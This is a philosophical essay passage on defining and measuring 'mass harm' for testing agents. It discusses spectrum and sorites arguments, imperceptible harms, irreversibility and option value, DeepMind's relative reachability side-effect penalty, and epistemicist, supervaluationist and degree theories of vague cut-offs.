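Liao and Lim do not propose it as a harm measure. They write about what people ought to do and take no position on which outcomes are worse, so the step from their view to a formula for H is open to dispute. They also accept some hard consequences, such as that saving one person's limb takes priority over giving a million comfortable people a million dollars each. Similarly, if a one-inch cut lies just above the line and a 0.9-inch cut just below it, one person with the longer cut takes priority over many with the shorter. They reply that the two cuts must differ more than they seem to, because the longer one is assumed to affect a basic function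 or create a real risk of infection. This is not very convincing for infection, because the risk presumably rises gradually with the length of the cut.

A floor also allows very large harms to go uncounted. If the agent in charge of the water supply of 50 million people causes each of them to lose six days of life, the total loss is about 820,000 years, twice the threshold, but H is zero.

### From death to a headache in small steps

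Some philosophers hold that no number of trivial losses can equal a grave one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the general form of this view superiority, meaning that some quantity of one good is better than any quantity of another. Applied to harms, it implies that some number of deaths is worse than any number of headaches. A floor on which losses count gives the same result, because losses below it add up to zero.

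The main argument against the view proceeds by small steps. Li (2006), in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, states it in three premises:

1. A sufficient number of slightly lesser harms always outweighs one greater harm.
2. Harms form a continuous range, so that below death there is always a slightly lesser harm, and another below that.
3. If A outweighs B and B outweighs C, then A outweighs C.

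The argument starts with one death. A person who becomes blind and deaf and loses all her limbs and much of her mental capacity is nearly as badly off as if she had died, so 100 such cases outweigh the death. Ten thousand cases of something slightly less terrible outweigh those 100. The steps continue through lost arms, hands and fingers to severe headaches and then mild ones. By the third premise, some number of mild headaches outweighs a death, and by the same reasoning some number would outweigh 10,000 deaths.

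The number of headaches needed may be far too large to occur in practice. If each step multiplies the number of victims by 100, the fifth step needs ten billion, more than the world's population. The argument therefore gives little reason to fear that a real agent will cause mass harm through headaches, but it does challenge the principle that no number of headaches would be enough.

Li accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Comparing groups of victims involves two variables, the severity of the harm and the number of people who suffer it. When the severities are almost equal, one can treat them as equal and compare only the number of victims. But this is an approximation, and approximate equality does not carry over a long series of comparisons. For example, 1.001 is roughly 1.002, and 1.002 is roughly 1.003, but a thousand such steps do not make 1 roughly equal to 2.

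In Li's example, a tyrant imposes a tax of 100 units on one man. It seems worse if two people pay 90 each, and worse again if four pay 80 each. Continued this way, the sequence ends with 4,096 people paying 1.25 units each. The total has risen to 5,120 units, but everybody can afford the tax, and Li thinks this is better than crushing one man. A critic might answer that each step could use 1,000 victims instead of 100, to be safe. Li replies that no number of headaches outweighs a death, because severity and number have no common scale.

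Li can reject the spectrum argument by denying that "worse than" is transitive, but someone who uses a criterion of the form H ≥ θ cannot. The order of numbers is transitive: if H is larger for A than for B, and larger for B than for C, it is larger for A than for C. If "worse than" is not transitive, no single number can represent how bad a harm is, and comparing H with θ is meaningless.

Li also sees the argument as a version of the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle in which one removes grains from a heap of sand, one at a time, and never finds the grain that made it a heap. Mozaffar Qizilbash is among several philosophers who have compared the two. If the comparison holds, the spectrum argument fails for whatever reason the heap argument fails, perhaps because "outweighs" is vague. (Why the heap argument fails is a question for theories of vagueness.)

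In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer compares the sorites with a spectrum that runs from ten billion excellent lives to a vast number of lives barely worth living. He applies most of his conclusions to the severity and number of harms too. Derek Parfit had rejected the comparison because each step of a sorites supposedly makes no difference, while each step of a spectrum makes things better. Pummer thinks this is too quick, because one can rewrite the spectrum to look just like a sorites. For harms, one can keep the single death fixed and ask at each step whether some number of the lesser harms at that step would be worse than the death. If the answer is yes at one step, it seems to be yes at the next.

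Pummer still thinks the two arguments need different answers. Drawing an arbitrary line between "heap" and "not a heap" does no harm, because in a borderline case both terms describe the same sand. But "worse than a death" and "not worse than a death" describe different states of affairs, so an arbitrary line between them would misrepresent the facts. Readers who doubt that there is always a fact about which of two outcomes is worse will find this less persuasive.

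His other objection is that a line makes value absurdly sensitive to small differences in suffering. Suppose the line falls between 29 and 30 days of severe pain, so that no number of people with 29 days is worse than 1,000 people with 30. A million people with 30 days is far worse than 1,000 people with 30. But if each of the million had one day less, their suffering would be no worse than that of the 1,000.

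To meet the objection that a million days is a large difference, Pummer reduces the victims' pain from 30 days to 29 one person at a time, adding any number of new victims with 29 days at each step. If the line holds, then at some step one person's thirtieth day must weigh at least as much as 29 days of severe pain for any number of other people. This is strange even if it is vague where that step falls.

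This is a strong objection to superiority as a claim about value, but it has less force against a floor adopted for a practical purpose. Pummer notes that a voting age of 18 is not absurdly sensitive in his sense, because the difference depends on the law and not on a day of age alone. People who write a criterion for mass harm can likewise set a floor of a week without believing that the seventh day transforms a loss. They then have to defend the floor by what it achieves, not as a fact about which harms matter.

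Barrington concludes that, given some modest further assumptions, superiority is also incompatible with separability, the principle that one may compare two outcomes while ignoring people whose welfare and existence are the same in both. Calculations of harm usually assume separability. Without it, an examiner might have to find out how people are doing on another continent before deciding whether an agent had caused mass harm on this one. A floor avoids this dependence, because one can calculate each victim's loss separately, but it does so by counting every trivial loss as zero.

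### Losses too small to notice

Counting a loss as zero seems most reasonable when the victim cannot feel it. Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about a thousand torturers. At first, each tortures one victim by pressing a button a thousand times. Later, each presses a button once, which turns up the current slightly for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse, and each can claim to have harmed no one.

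In the benevolent version, 10,000 men lie in the desert in agonising thirst, and 10,000 other people each have a pint of water. These donors can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man one ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. If a drop makes no difference to anyone's thirst, it is hard to say why any donor should give. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has applied similar reasoning to climate change, arguing that a drive on one Sunday causes no storm, flood or drought and so harms nobody.

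In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett tries to refute the principle behind such reasoning, that adding or removing one drop of water can never make a person's suffering better or worse. An obvious objection to the principle is that a pint consists of drops, so if no drop helps, a pint cannot help either. Julia Nefsky replies that this is a sorites argument, and that the same reasoning would prove there are no vague boundaries. Some philosophers avoid that problem by asking the thirsty man how he feels after each drop. His answer must change at some point, but Nefsky doubts that a change in his answer always reflects a change in how he feels.

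Barnett's argument against the principle doesn't need a long series of steps. Suppose there are 5,000 pints of water for 10,000 travellers, and somebody has found the distribution that relieves the most suffering. No canteen holds more than a pint, so at least 5,000 people have some water. Now take a drop from each of them. If the principle is true, nobody suffers more, and the drops add up to at least half a pint, which can relieve the suffering of someone who needs it. The new distribution therefore relieves more suffering than the one that was supposed to relieve the most. A defender of the principle can reply that there is no single best distribution, because suffering may be too imprecise for there to be one.

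The next case rules out this reply. Ten thousand travellers stand on a staircase of 10,000 steps, one on each step. The canteen on the first step contains one drop, the canteen on the second contains two, and so on up to a full pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top and everyone else move down one step. The others lose a drop each, which makes no difference according to the principle, while she gains nearly a pint, so total suffering should fall. But afterwards there is again one traveller on every step, and if the travellers are all alike, total suffering has not fallen, so the lost drops must have mattered.

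This argument shows that at least one of the lost drops must matter. It does not quite establish Barnett's conclusion that even the tiniest contributions matter, because some drops still might not. But if suffering can be added up at all, the welfare lost through the 9,999 drops must total as much as the one traveller gains. The average lost drop then does a definite amount of harm, and an agent who doesn't know which drops matter should expect to do harm with each one.

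A real loss might also carry less weight because so many people share it, a possibility Barnett leaves open. Voorhoeve's view would require the move on the staircase, because one person's claim to a pint is strong and nobody else's claim to a drop is relevant to it. But if the travellers make the same move 10,000 times, everyone is back on the original step, even though each move looked like an improvement.

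A floor on individual losses has the same weakness if one applies it to each act separately. Suppose an agent tips one drop out of each of 10,000 full canteens, and does this 10,000 times. No traveller loses more than a drop in any one act, so every act has an H of zero, and so does their sum, even though each traveller ends up losing a pint and every canteen is empty. The floor has to apply to each person's total loss over the whole unit of evaluation.

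## Irreversibility as the measure

A count of deaths or a sum of lost welfare measures the size of a harm but not whether anyone can repair it. Some writers consider permanent harm the gravest kind and think the harm measure, H, should record what people can no longer get back.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

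Bostrom takes the reason for this focus from Derek Parfit, who compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could still have a long history ahead of them. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, Bostrom calculates that at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number.

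Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* calls a harm "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways of coping, however great the destruction. Permanence cannot be the only measure in a test of benevolence, because an agent that killed 99% of humanity would pass if the remaining 80 million people eventually rebuilt what they had lost. The definition may work well for setting priorities among risks, which was Bostrom's aim. A criterion for agents could use permanence as a further ground for failing, alongside deaths or lost welfare.

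### Potential is a matter of degree

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, test Bostrom's definition on a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If this does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition excludes the kind of event it is meant to cover. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential "isn't binary" and define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

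Suppose a regime takes over and leaves a 1% chance of escape. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 1. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as catastrophes because each destroys most of the remaining expected value, although the first loss is 99 times as large as the second. Only the takeover would exceed a threshold fixed at a loss of 50.

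Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar conclusion after considering other meanings of "potential". If it means the value of the best future still possible, the regime destroys none of it, because escape is possible. Defining it as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could also fails, because many scenarios are feared precisely because people would not act well. Greaves therefore prefers expected value. She calls the "large fraction" vague or arbitrary, and thinks that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. The definition therefore still needs a cut-off on size, even though it started from permanence.

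### What an option is worth

Economists arrived at permanence through different reasoning. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, asked what a decision-maker gives up by acting irreversibly before the facts are known.

Suppose a town can build a port on a marsh, which would permanently destroy the marsh. In the first period, the port would bring in $55 million and the marsh $30 million, mostly from fishing. In the second, the port would bring in $50 million, while the marsh would be worth $120 million if it turns out to protect the town from floods and $10 million if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the town will know which is true by the start of the second period.

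| Plan | First period | Second period, expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| Keep the marsh for good | 30 | ½ × 120 + ½ × 10 = 65 | 95 |
| Keep the marsh now, decide later | 30 | ½ × 120 + ½ × 50 = 85 | 115 |

A town that compares only the first two plans will build. It does better to wait, because it can then keep the marsh if the marsh is valuable and build if it isn't. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the option value as

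option value = E[max(port, marsh)] − max(E[port], E[marsh]) = 85 − 65 = 20

where E is the expected value and both terms refer to the second period. It is the value of learning, on condition that the town has kept its choice open. The chapter on the subject in a cost-benefit manual, OECD's *Quasi-option value*, subtracts the better of the two fixed plans from the value of waiting, which gives 115 − 105 = 10. Fisher's figure is never negative, and it is zero if the town will learn nothing by waiting. The figure from OECD can fall below zero, because it also counts the income the town gives up in the first period. If the town learned nothing, waiting would be worth 30 + 65 = 95, which is 10 less than building now.

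This supports the idea that permanence makes a loss worse. If the town builds, there is a one-in-two chance that it will later have a port worth 50 when it could have had a marsh worth 120. But option value is an amount of money, and it can be small. According to OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to other countries. Doing nothing can also close options. OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government cannot recover what it spends if it acts or undo the warming if it waits.

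### The states still within reach

A formal measure must identify which options an act closes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed such a measure at the AI company DeepMind, for agents that should do a task without needless damage, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Victoria Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the measure compares the options an agent has after a course of action with those it would have had if it had done nothing.

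The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance no longer matters and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

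The simplest test of irreversibility is whether the agent can get back to where it started. Krakovna and colleagues object that this test gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred. It also stops working after the first irreversible act. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the work gives the example of making an omelette. Once the cook has broken the eggs, the starting state can't be recovered, so any further damage adds no penalty.

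Relative reachability replaces the single starting state with an average over all states. If s is the current state and s′ the comparison state (whose choice is a separate problem), then

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

where the sum runs over all n states x. Each state counts by how much harder it has become to reach, and states that have become easier to reach do not offset the others.

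In the paper's own example, a room contains two vases and the only possible acts are breaking one of them or doing nothing.

| State | Reachable states |
|---|---|
| A: both intact | A, B, C, D |
| B: first vase broken | B, D |
| C: second vase broken | C, D |
| D: both broken | D |

Breaking the first vase moves the room from A to B. A and C can then no longer be reached, so with γ = 1, d(B; A) = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the result is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475, because C was one step away from A and its loss counts slightly less. Breaking both vases leaves only D reachable, and d(D; A) is 3/4 with γ = 1.

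In a small simulated world, a box blocks an agent's way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can no longer move it, and a slightly longer path leaves it movable. Agents with a penalty based on relative reachability took the longer path, as Krakovna and colleagues wanted, while agents with a penalty based only on getting back to the comparison state took the shortest one.

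It is less convincing as a measure of how much harm an agent has done. Breaking the second vase adds only 1/4, although it is just like the first. In a room with a hundred vases, each broken vase halves the number of states within reach, so breaking k of them gives d = 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. One broken vase scores 0.5 and a hundred score almost exactly 1, so destroying the whole collection counts as only about twice as bad as breaking one vase.

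### Which losses matter

A usable measure of irreversibility has to ignore both trivial losses and far-fetched recoveries. Taken literally, hardly any act is reversible. Burnt petrol does not turn back into petrol, and a conversation leaves traces in two memories. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* points out that, in a sense, someone who does not act at a given time can never do exactly the same thing later. But nothing is literally irreversible either, because, as Greaves notes, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom even after extinction.

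Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, since people value some states far more than others. If the second vase were a city's only reservoir, destroying the reservoir would score 1/2 without weights, the same as breaking the vase. The weights might instead be 0.50 for the state with both intact, 0.48 for the state with only the vase broken, and 0.01 for each of the two states without a reservoir. Destroying the reservoir then scores 0.98, which seems right, but breaking the vase still scores 0.51. Breaking the vase makes the state with both intact unreachable, and the sum counts that state's full weight even though the next best state is nearly as good.

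An appendix to the same paper addresses this by giving partial credit for reaching a state similar to the lost one. If the world without the vase is 99% similar to the world with it, breaking the vase scores about 0.005. The score is still above zero, as it will be for nearly every act, so a criterion needs a threshold somewhere between 0.005 and 0.98. Choosing that threshold again means deciding how much is too much, and the answer now also depends on a judgement of similarity.

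People differ over whether a change has been reversed. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, gives the example of an agent that kicks over a bucket of water. Refilling the bucket with any water restores it for someone who needs water, but not for a widow who was keeping the water from her husband's last bath. The agent cannot tell from the water itself which case it is in.

### Cost, time and who does the repair

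Damage to a river may be reversible for a rich country and irreversible for a poor one. *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* therefore treats reversibility as a quantity, the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to the earlier state. The quality of the restored state can also vary. The OECD notes that a secondary forest growing where farmers cleared a primary one may look just like it, but its ecology will be different.

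Relative reachability accounts for time through γ but leaves out cost, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. With γ = 0.99 per year, a lake that takes a century to recover has a reachability of about 0.37, so the measure counts nearly two-thirds of the lake as lost. With γ = 1, the lake counts as fully recoverable even if recovery takes a million years.

The formula also assumes that the agent does the repair. Because the maximum is over the agent's policies, R measures what the agent could restore if it tried. Suppose an agent encrypts the control software of a national electricity grid and keeps the only key. With γ = 1, this act scores zero because the agent could restore the power at any time, even if it never intends to. For a criterion of mass harm, R should surely measure what people could restore without the agent's help.

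Full repair also doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. If the agent hands over the key after a month, the grid is as it was, but patients have died and millions of people have spent a month without power. The deaths are irreversible, but a measure based only on the grid leaves them out. Greaves describes a more extreme case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in unmitigated torture, and everything returns to normal after the year 2200. The loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, yet it is not permanent. She sees some reason to exclude the case from a definition of existential catastrophe, because nothing like it is among the real dangers. A criterion that covers every situation an agent could meet can't exclude it for that reason.

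### The fifteenth step

Permanence also behaves differently from deaths and lost welfare when harms accumulate. A hypothetical fish stock starts at 100 and can return to that level if fishing stops while it is at 30 or above, but it never recovers from below 30. An agent removes 5 at each step, too quickly for the stock to recover between steps.

After fourteen steps the stock is at 30, and the agent's actions are still reversible. The fifteenth step removes no more fish than any other, but it takes the stock to 25 and is irreversible. With γ = 1, the reachability of a full stock is 1 after each of the first fourteen steps and 0 after the fifteenth. If a different boat had taken each catch, this measure would attribute the whole loss to the last skipper and none to the other fourteen. That is hard to accept, since the fifteenth catch was irreversible only because of the earlier ones.

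Discounting gives an earlier but misleading signal. Suppose the stock regains 5 a year once fishing stops, and γ is 0.9 per year. The reachability of a full stock then falls gradually, to 0.9 after one step and 0.23 after fourteen. A second stock that could recover from any level would show the same figures up to that point, and 0.21 after the fifteenth step. The decline therefore shows how long recovery would take, but not how close the stock is to collapse.

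To predict the collapse, a criterion has to track the current stock, the level below which it cannot recover, and how much the agent's policy will remove next. A running total of the agent's catch is not enough. If a second fleet also takes 5 at each step, the stock falls to 30 after seven steps and the eighth takes it below the critical level, when the agent has taken only 40. The critical level is usually uncertain too. If it could be anywhere between 20 and 40, an agent fishing alone may already cause irreversible harm at the thirteenth step, which takes the stock from 40 to 35.

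An agent that knows all this and refuses every irreversible step will stop at 30. That is better than collapse, but it leaves the stock with no margin, so a single warm summer that kills a few more fish would still cause a collapse.

The stock can pass the critical level without anyone in the harbour noticing. The boats land 5 at the fifteenth step, as they did at the first, and keep doing so until the twentieth. The nets first come up empty at step twenty-one, six steps too late. Krakovna and colleagues consider a small version of this problem in which an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact but will break when it reaches the end, so they compare how things would develop from each state if the agent did nothing more. Greaves describes a dictatorship that is permanent from the day it takes over, though everyone outside its inner core keeps hoping it will fall. In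 her view, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and later discovering that there is no way out would only be evidence of it.

The last chance to act can come even earlier if the agent is slow to stop. Suppose an order to end the fishing takes effect only after three more steps. Someone must then give the order by the end of the eleventh step, when the stock is at 45 and could still recover completely.

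## Where the cut-off lies when "mass harm" is vague

Biology sets the critical level for the fish stock in the last example, whether or not anyone knows what that level is. Nothing comparable seems to set the number of deaths at which a harm becomes mass harm. Ten million deaths clearly qualify and one clearly does not, but many numbers in between are unclear cases.

As with the heap of sand, the sorites paradox turns this into an argument that the term is useless:

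1. Ten million deaths are mass harm.
2. If some number of deaths is mass harm, one death fewer is mass harm too.
3. Therefore, one death is mass harm.

Applying premise 2 a total of 9,999,999 times leads from ten million deaths to one. A reader of AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, made the same argument about genocide and concluded that the label was "kind of subjective and meaningless". The argument fits "mass harm" better, because genocide in law depends on an intent to destroy a group and not on a number. The argument also works in reverse. One death is not mass harm, and if one more never makes the difference, ten million deaths are not mass harm either.

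Asgeirsson goes through the possible replies in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. Rejecting premise 1 means that no number of deaths is mass harm, so every agent would meet the criterion. Accepting the conclusion turns the criterion into a ban on causing even one death. A more radical reply is that each step is valid but a long chain of them is not. Most theorists of vagueness reject premise 2 instead. In ordinary logic, however, if premise 2 is false, some number of deaths is mass harm while one fewer is not. Theories of vagueness differ on how to understand that number.

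### Vague, arbitrary or unknown

People who object to a cut-off may mean that it is unknown, vague or arbitrary. A cut-off is unknown if it has a definite position that nobody has found, like the critical level of the fish stock. The 2025 paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defines the other two terms. A cut-off is vague if some cases are clear but others remain unsettled even for someone who knows all the facts. It is arbitrary if nobody has a sufficient reason for placing it at one point instead of another.

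An exact cut-off can still be arbitrary. A voting age of 18 is exact and well known, but no principle supports choosing it over 18 and one month. The freezing point of water is exact but not arbitrary, because chemistry explains it. Research can find an unknown cut-off, and stipulating a number can replace a vague one, but neither supplies the reason that an arbitrary one needs.

Philosophers often answer the charge that a threshold is arbitrary by saying that it is merely vague. The paper rejects this answer because the range of unclear cases has boundaries too. If the unclear cases of mass harm start at 1,000 deaths, one can still ask why they don't start at 999. The paper adds that vagueness is tolerable when little depends on it, as when parents let a child play outside until it gets dark, but not when the stakes are high.

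The examples below assume that any cut-off from 1,000 to 100,000 deaths is a reasonable reading of "mass harm". Fewer than 1,000 deaths is then clearly not mass harm, and 100,000 or more clearly is. An agent is considering a plan that is certain to kill 10,000 people.

### An exact line that nobody can know

Epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. In their view, harm becomes mass harm at an exact number of deaths, perhaps 8,341, but nobody can find out which number it is. Timothy Williamson, who gave the best-known defence of the theory in 1994, argues that a word's boundary depends on how a whole community uses it, and that slight changes in use would move it. Even someone who correctly guessed 8,341 would not know it was the boundary, because they could easily have been wrong.

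In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) asks what such theories imply for someone who has to act. Suppose you may have promised Mary your vote at a party. If you have forgotten what you said, you are uncertain in the ordinary way. If you remember every word but were so drunk that it is unclear whether you could make a promise, the case is borderline. An epistemicist would say that you are uncertain about a fact in both cases and can decide in the same way.

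The agent with the plan can therefore treat the cut-off as an unknown quantity. Suppose it thinks the cut-off is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000, and spreads its probability evenly over the logarithm of the number. The plan then has a 50% chance of being mass harm. If the risk limit, ε, is 1%, the largest harm the agent may do with certainty is

1,000 × 10^0.02 ≈ 1,047 deaths

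With a strict risk limit, the agent behaves almost as if the cut-off were at the bottom of the range.

This calculation treats the position of the cut-off as an ordinary fact. Williams thinks uncertainty about facts should affect what people do, but uncertainty about moral principles should not. If the cut-off is a matter of moral principle, the probability that 10,000 deaths are mass harm is either 0 or 1, and the agent cannot tell which. Williams leans towards treating uncertainty about the cut-off as factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

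He also doubts that Williamson's explanation works for moral words. People on two planets might both use "permissible" to praise, blame and guide action, but apply it according to Kant's ethics on one planet and according to the consequences of acts on the other. A visitor would conclude that the two peoples mean the same thing by the word but disagree about what is permissible. If such a large difference in use doesn't change the meaning, a slight one will hardly move the boundary, so Williamson's explanation of why nobody can know where the boundary is fails. This objection affects "mass harm" if the term means "harm that nobody may ever cause", but probably not if it just means "a very large number of deaths".

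The range from 1,000 to 100,000 is itself uncertain, because it is as unclear where the borderline cases begin as where mass harm begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. An epistemicist can say that the ends of the range are also exact but unknown, so the agent should allow for cut-offs outside it. If the agent gives a 5% probability to cut-offs between 100 and 1,000, again spread evenly over the logarithm, the largest harm allowed by a risk limit of 1% falls from 1,047 deaths to 158. The agent's conduct then depends mainly on the part of its estimate with the least support.

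### Judging by every admissible cut-off

Supervaluationists think the way people use "mass harm" excludes some cut-offs, such as three deaths, but leaves many others equally acceptable, with no hidden correct one among them. They call each acceptable way of making the term exact an admissible sharpening. On the usual version of the theory, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

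"Ten thousand deaths are mass harm" is true with a cut-off of 5,000 and false with one of 50,000, so it is neither true nor false. Premise 2 of the sorites argument is false because every sharpening of "mass harm" has some number at which one more death turns a lesser harm into mass harm, though no single number does this on every sharpening.

This leaves open what the agent should do, and the same criterion can lead to two policies whose cut-offs differ by a factor of a hundred. The agent's working cut-off is 1,000 deaths if it avoids everything that counts as mass harm on at least one admissible cut-off, and 100,000 if it avoids only what counts as mass harm on all of them.

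Defenders of the cautious policy can start from the principle that it is wrong to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to bring about. Williams mentions that one might extend this principle from risk to indeterminacy, so that an agent must avoid any outcome that is not clearly free of mass harm. The extension makes sense for a safety test, but it also forbids acts that are only borderline cases of mass harm, and one of these may be the only way to prevent something worse.

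The wording of the criterion may unintentionally determine how borderline cases count. Williams imagines a bowerbird that values blue things and can make either one blue object or two that are borderline blue. If the value of an outcome is the number of blue things in it, it is unclear what the bird should do. If the value is the number of things of which it is *true* that they are blue, then the two borderline objects add no value and the bird should make the single blue one, at least on theories where borderline statements are not true.

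The rules "never cause mass harm" and "never act when it is true that the act would cause mass harm" are equivalent in ordinary logic, but they differ for someone who holds that borderline statements are not true. If ten thousand deaths are a borderline case of mass harm, the first rule leaves it unclear whether causing them is forbidden, while the second allows it.

Higher-order vagueness is a serious problem for the cautious policy, because "admissible" is vague too. If the lowest admissible cut-off could be anywhere from 500 to 2,000, a cautious agent will use 500. The same doubt then arises about 500, and an agent that responds each time by lowering the cut-off could end up close to a single death, as in the sorites argument. To prevent this, somebody has to stipulate a lowest cut-off.

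### Degrees of mass harm

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. A simple version for mass harm gives 1,000 deaths a degree of 0 and 100,000 deaths a degree of 1, with a ramp in between:

degree = (log₁₀ D − 3) ÷ 2

where D is the number of deaths.

| Deaths | Degree to which they are mass harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or fewer | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 |
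| 20,000 | 0.65 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 or more | 1 |

The ramp explains why premise 2 seems so plausible. Going from 10,000 deaths to 9,999 lowers the degree by only about 0.00002. No step lowers it by much more than 0.0002, but together the 99,000 steps lower it from 1 to 0.

On a logarithmic scale, doubling the number of deaths always adds the same amount to the degree of mass harm within the range. On an ordinary scale, 10,000 deaths would have a degree of only 0.09. How people use "mass harm" probably doesn't determine which scale is right, so whoever draws the ramp has to choose.

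Williams thinks degree theory gives better guidance than other theories that depart from ordinary logic. The natural rule under this theory is to choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. If the agent must choose between a plan that kills 5,000 people (mass harm to degree 0.35) and one that kills 20,000 (degree 0.65), it should choose the first.

The criterion needs a limit on the degree of mass harm if it is to show whether an agent passes a test, and not just compare options. A limit of 0.5 would bring back a sharp cut-off at 10,000 deaths. The criterion could instead require the expected degree of mass harm to stay below ε. This gives the same figures as the epistemicist's calculation, because the ramp has the same shape as the agent's probabilities. An epistemicist would say that killing 10,000 people has a 50% chance of being mass harm, and a degree theorist would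 say that it is certainly mass harm to degree 0.5. With a limit of 1%, both would stop the agent at 1,047 deaths.

The ramp is also more exact than the word it describes. It has corners at 1,000 and 100,000, and it is hard to say why 10,000 deaths should get 0.50 and not 0.48. A smooth curve avoids the corners, for example

degree = 1 ÷ (1 + (10,000 ÷ D)²)

This gives 1,000 deaths a degree of about 0.01, 100,000 deaths about 0.99, and a single death one in a hundred million. If an agent may never do anything that is mass harm to any degree, it would be forbidden to cause even one death, so the smooth curve also needs a cut-off.

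### Making up one's mind

Moral borderline cases also arise outside mass harm. *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales, 2017) describes Tom Dougherty's example of someone who can save either a friend or a number of strangers. It is permissible to save the friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many. Dougherty thinks that for some number in between, it is indeterminate whether saving the friend is permissible.

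Williams thinks that a person in such a case has to make up their mind. His earlier paper, *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), describes rational agents as settling the question capriciously, even at random, and then being bound by that choice in later decisions. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, he argues that an agent may do anything that is not clearly impermissible. Nobody can condemn the choice from a neutral position, because condemning it requires taking a side on the indeterminate question.

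For mass harm, this would permit the plan that kills 10,000 people, as long as the agent goes on treating 10,000 deaths as too few for mass harm. That is very lenient for a test of benevolence. But Williams adds that a moral agent will take a clearly permissible option when one is available, because a capricious choice is an unreliable way of doing right. Most agents can drop a deadly plan, so the lenient rule matters mainly when every option is borderline. Random choice also suits one person better than a widely used computer program, because one copy of the program might settle on a cut-off of 5,000 and another on 50,000 while each stayed consistent.

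Bales objects that Williams's rule permits options that nobody should choose. Suppose a dam operator has to flood one of two valleys, killing 10,000 people in one or 20,000 in the other. Each flood is a borderline case of mass harm, so Williams's rule on its own allows either. But a cut-off of 15,000 would make only the larger flood mass harm, and no cut-off would make only the smaller one mass harm. Bales holds that one should never choose an option if another is at least as good on every way of making "mass harm" precise and better on some. The operator must therefore flood the valley with 10,000 people, even though it remains unclear whether this is mass harm.

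### Moral bans that give way

Moral philosophers have long argued about similar cut-offs. Deontologists believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the best results. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes a moderate version, threshold deontology, that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. It holds that one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that one may, and perhaps must, if enough lives are at stake. This ban stops applying at some number of lives, whereas a ban on mass harm applies only once the harm reaches some number of lives.

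Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, tests the view on a series of 400 cases. In each case, terrorists will kill a number of hostages unless you murder one innocent person. Act 1 is the murder that saves one hostage, Act 2 the one that saves two, and so on up to Act 400. Suppose that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. Then there should be a number of hostages at which the act becomes right. There seems to be no non-arbitrary way to specify that number, yet the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

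Some people say that a wise person will judge where the line falls. Ellis replies that judgement must be based on reasons, and nobody has named any that favour one number over the next. Others say that the line exists but is unknown, which he finds hard to believe because it is difficult to imagine what one could learn about Act 27 that would explain why murder becomes right there.

The most popular reply is that the change is gradual, like the change from red to orange. Ellis accepts that it may be, but a claim that the change happens roughly between Act 50 and Act 60 needs a reason as much as a claim that it happens at Act 56, and so does a claim about a range with blurred ends. People's agreement settles where the unclear shades of colour are, but he argues that it cannot settle a moral question in the same way, because people must be able to criticise the morality of their own group.

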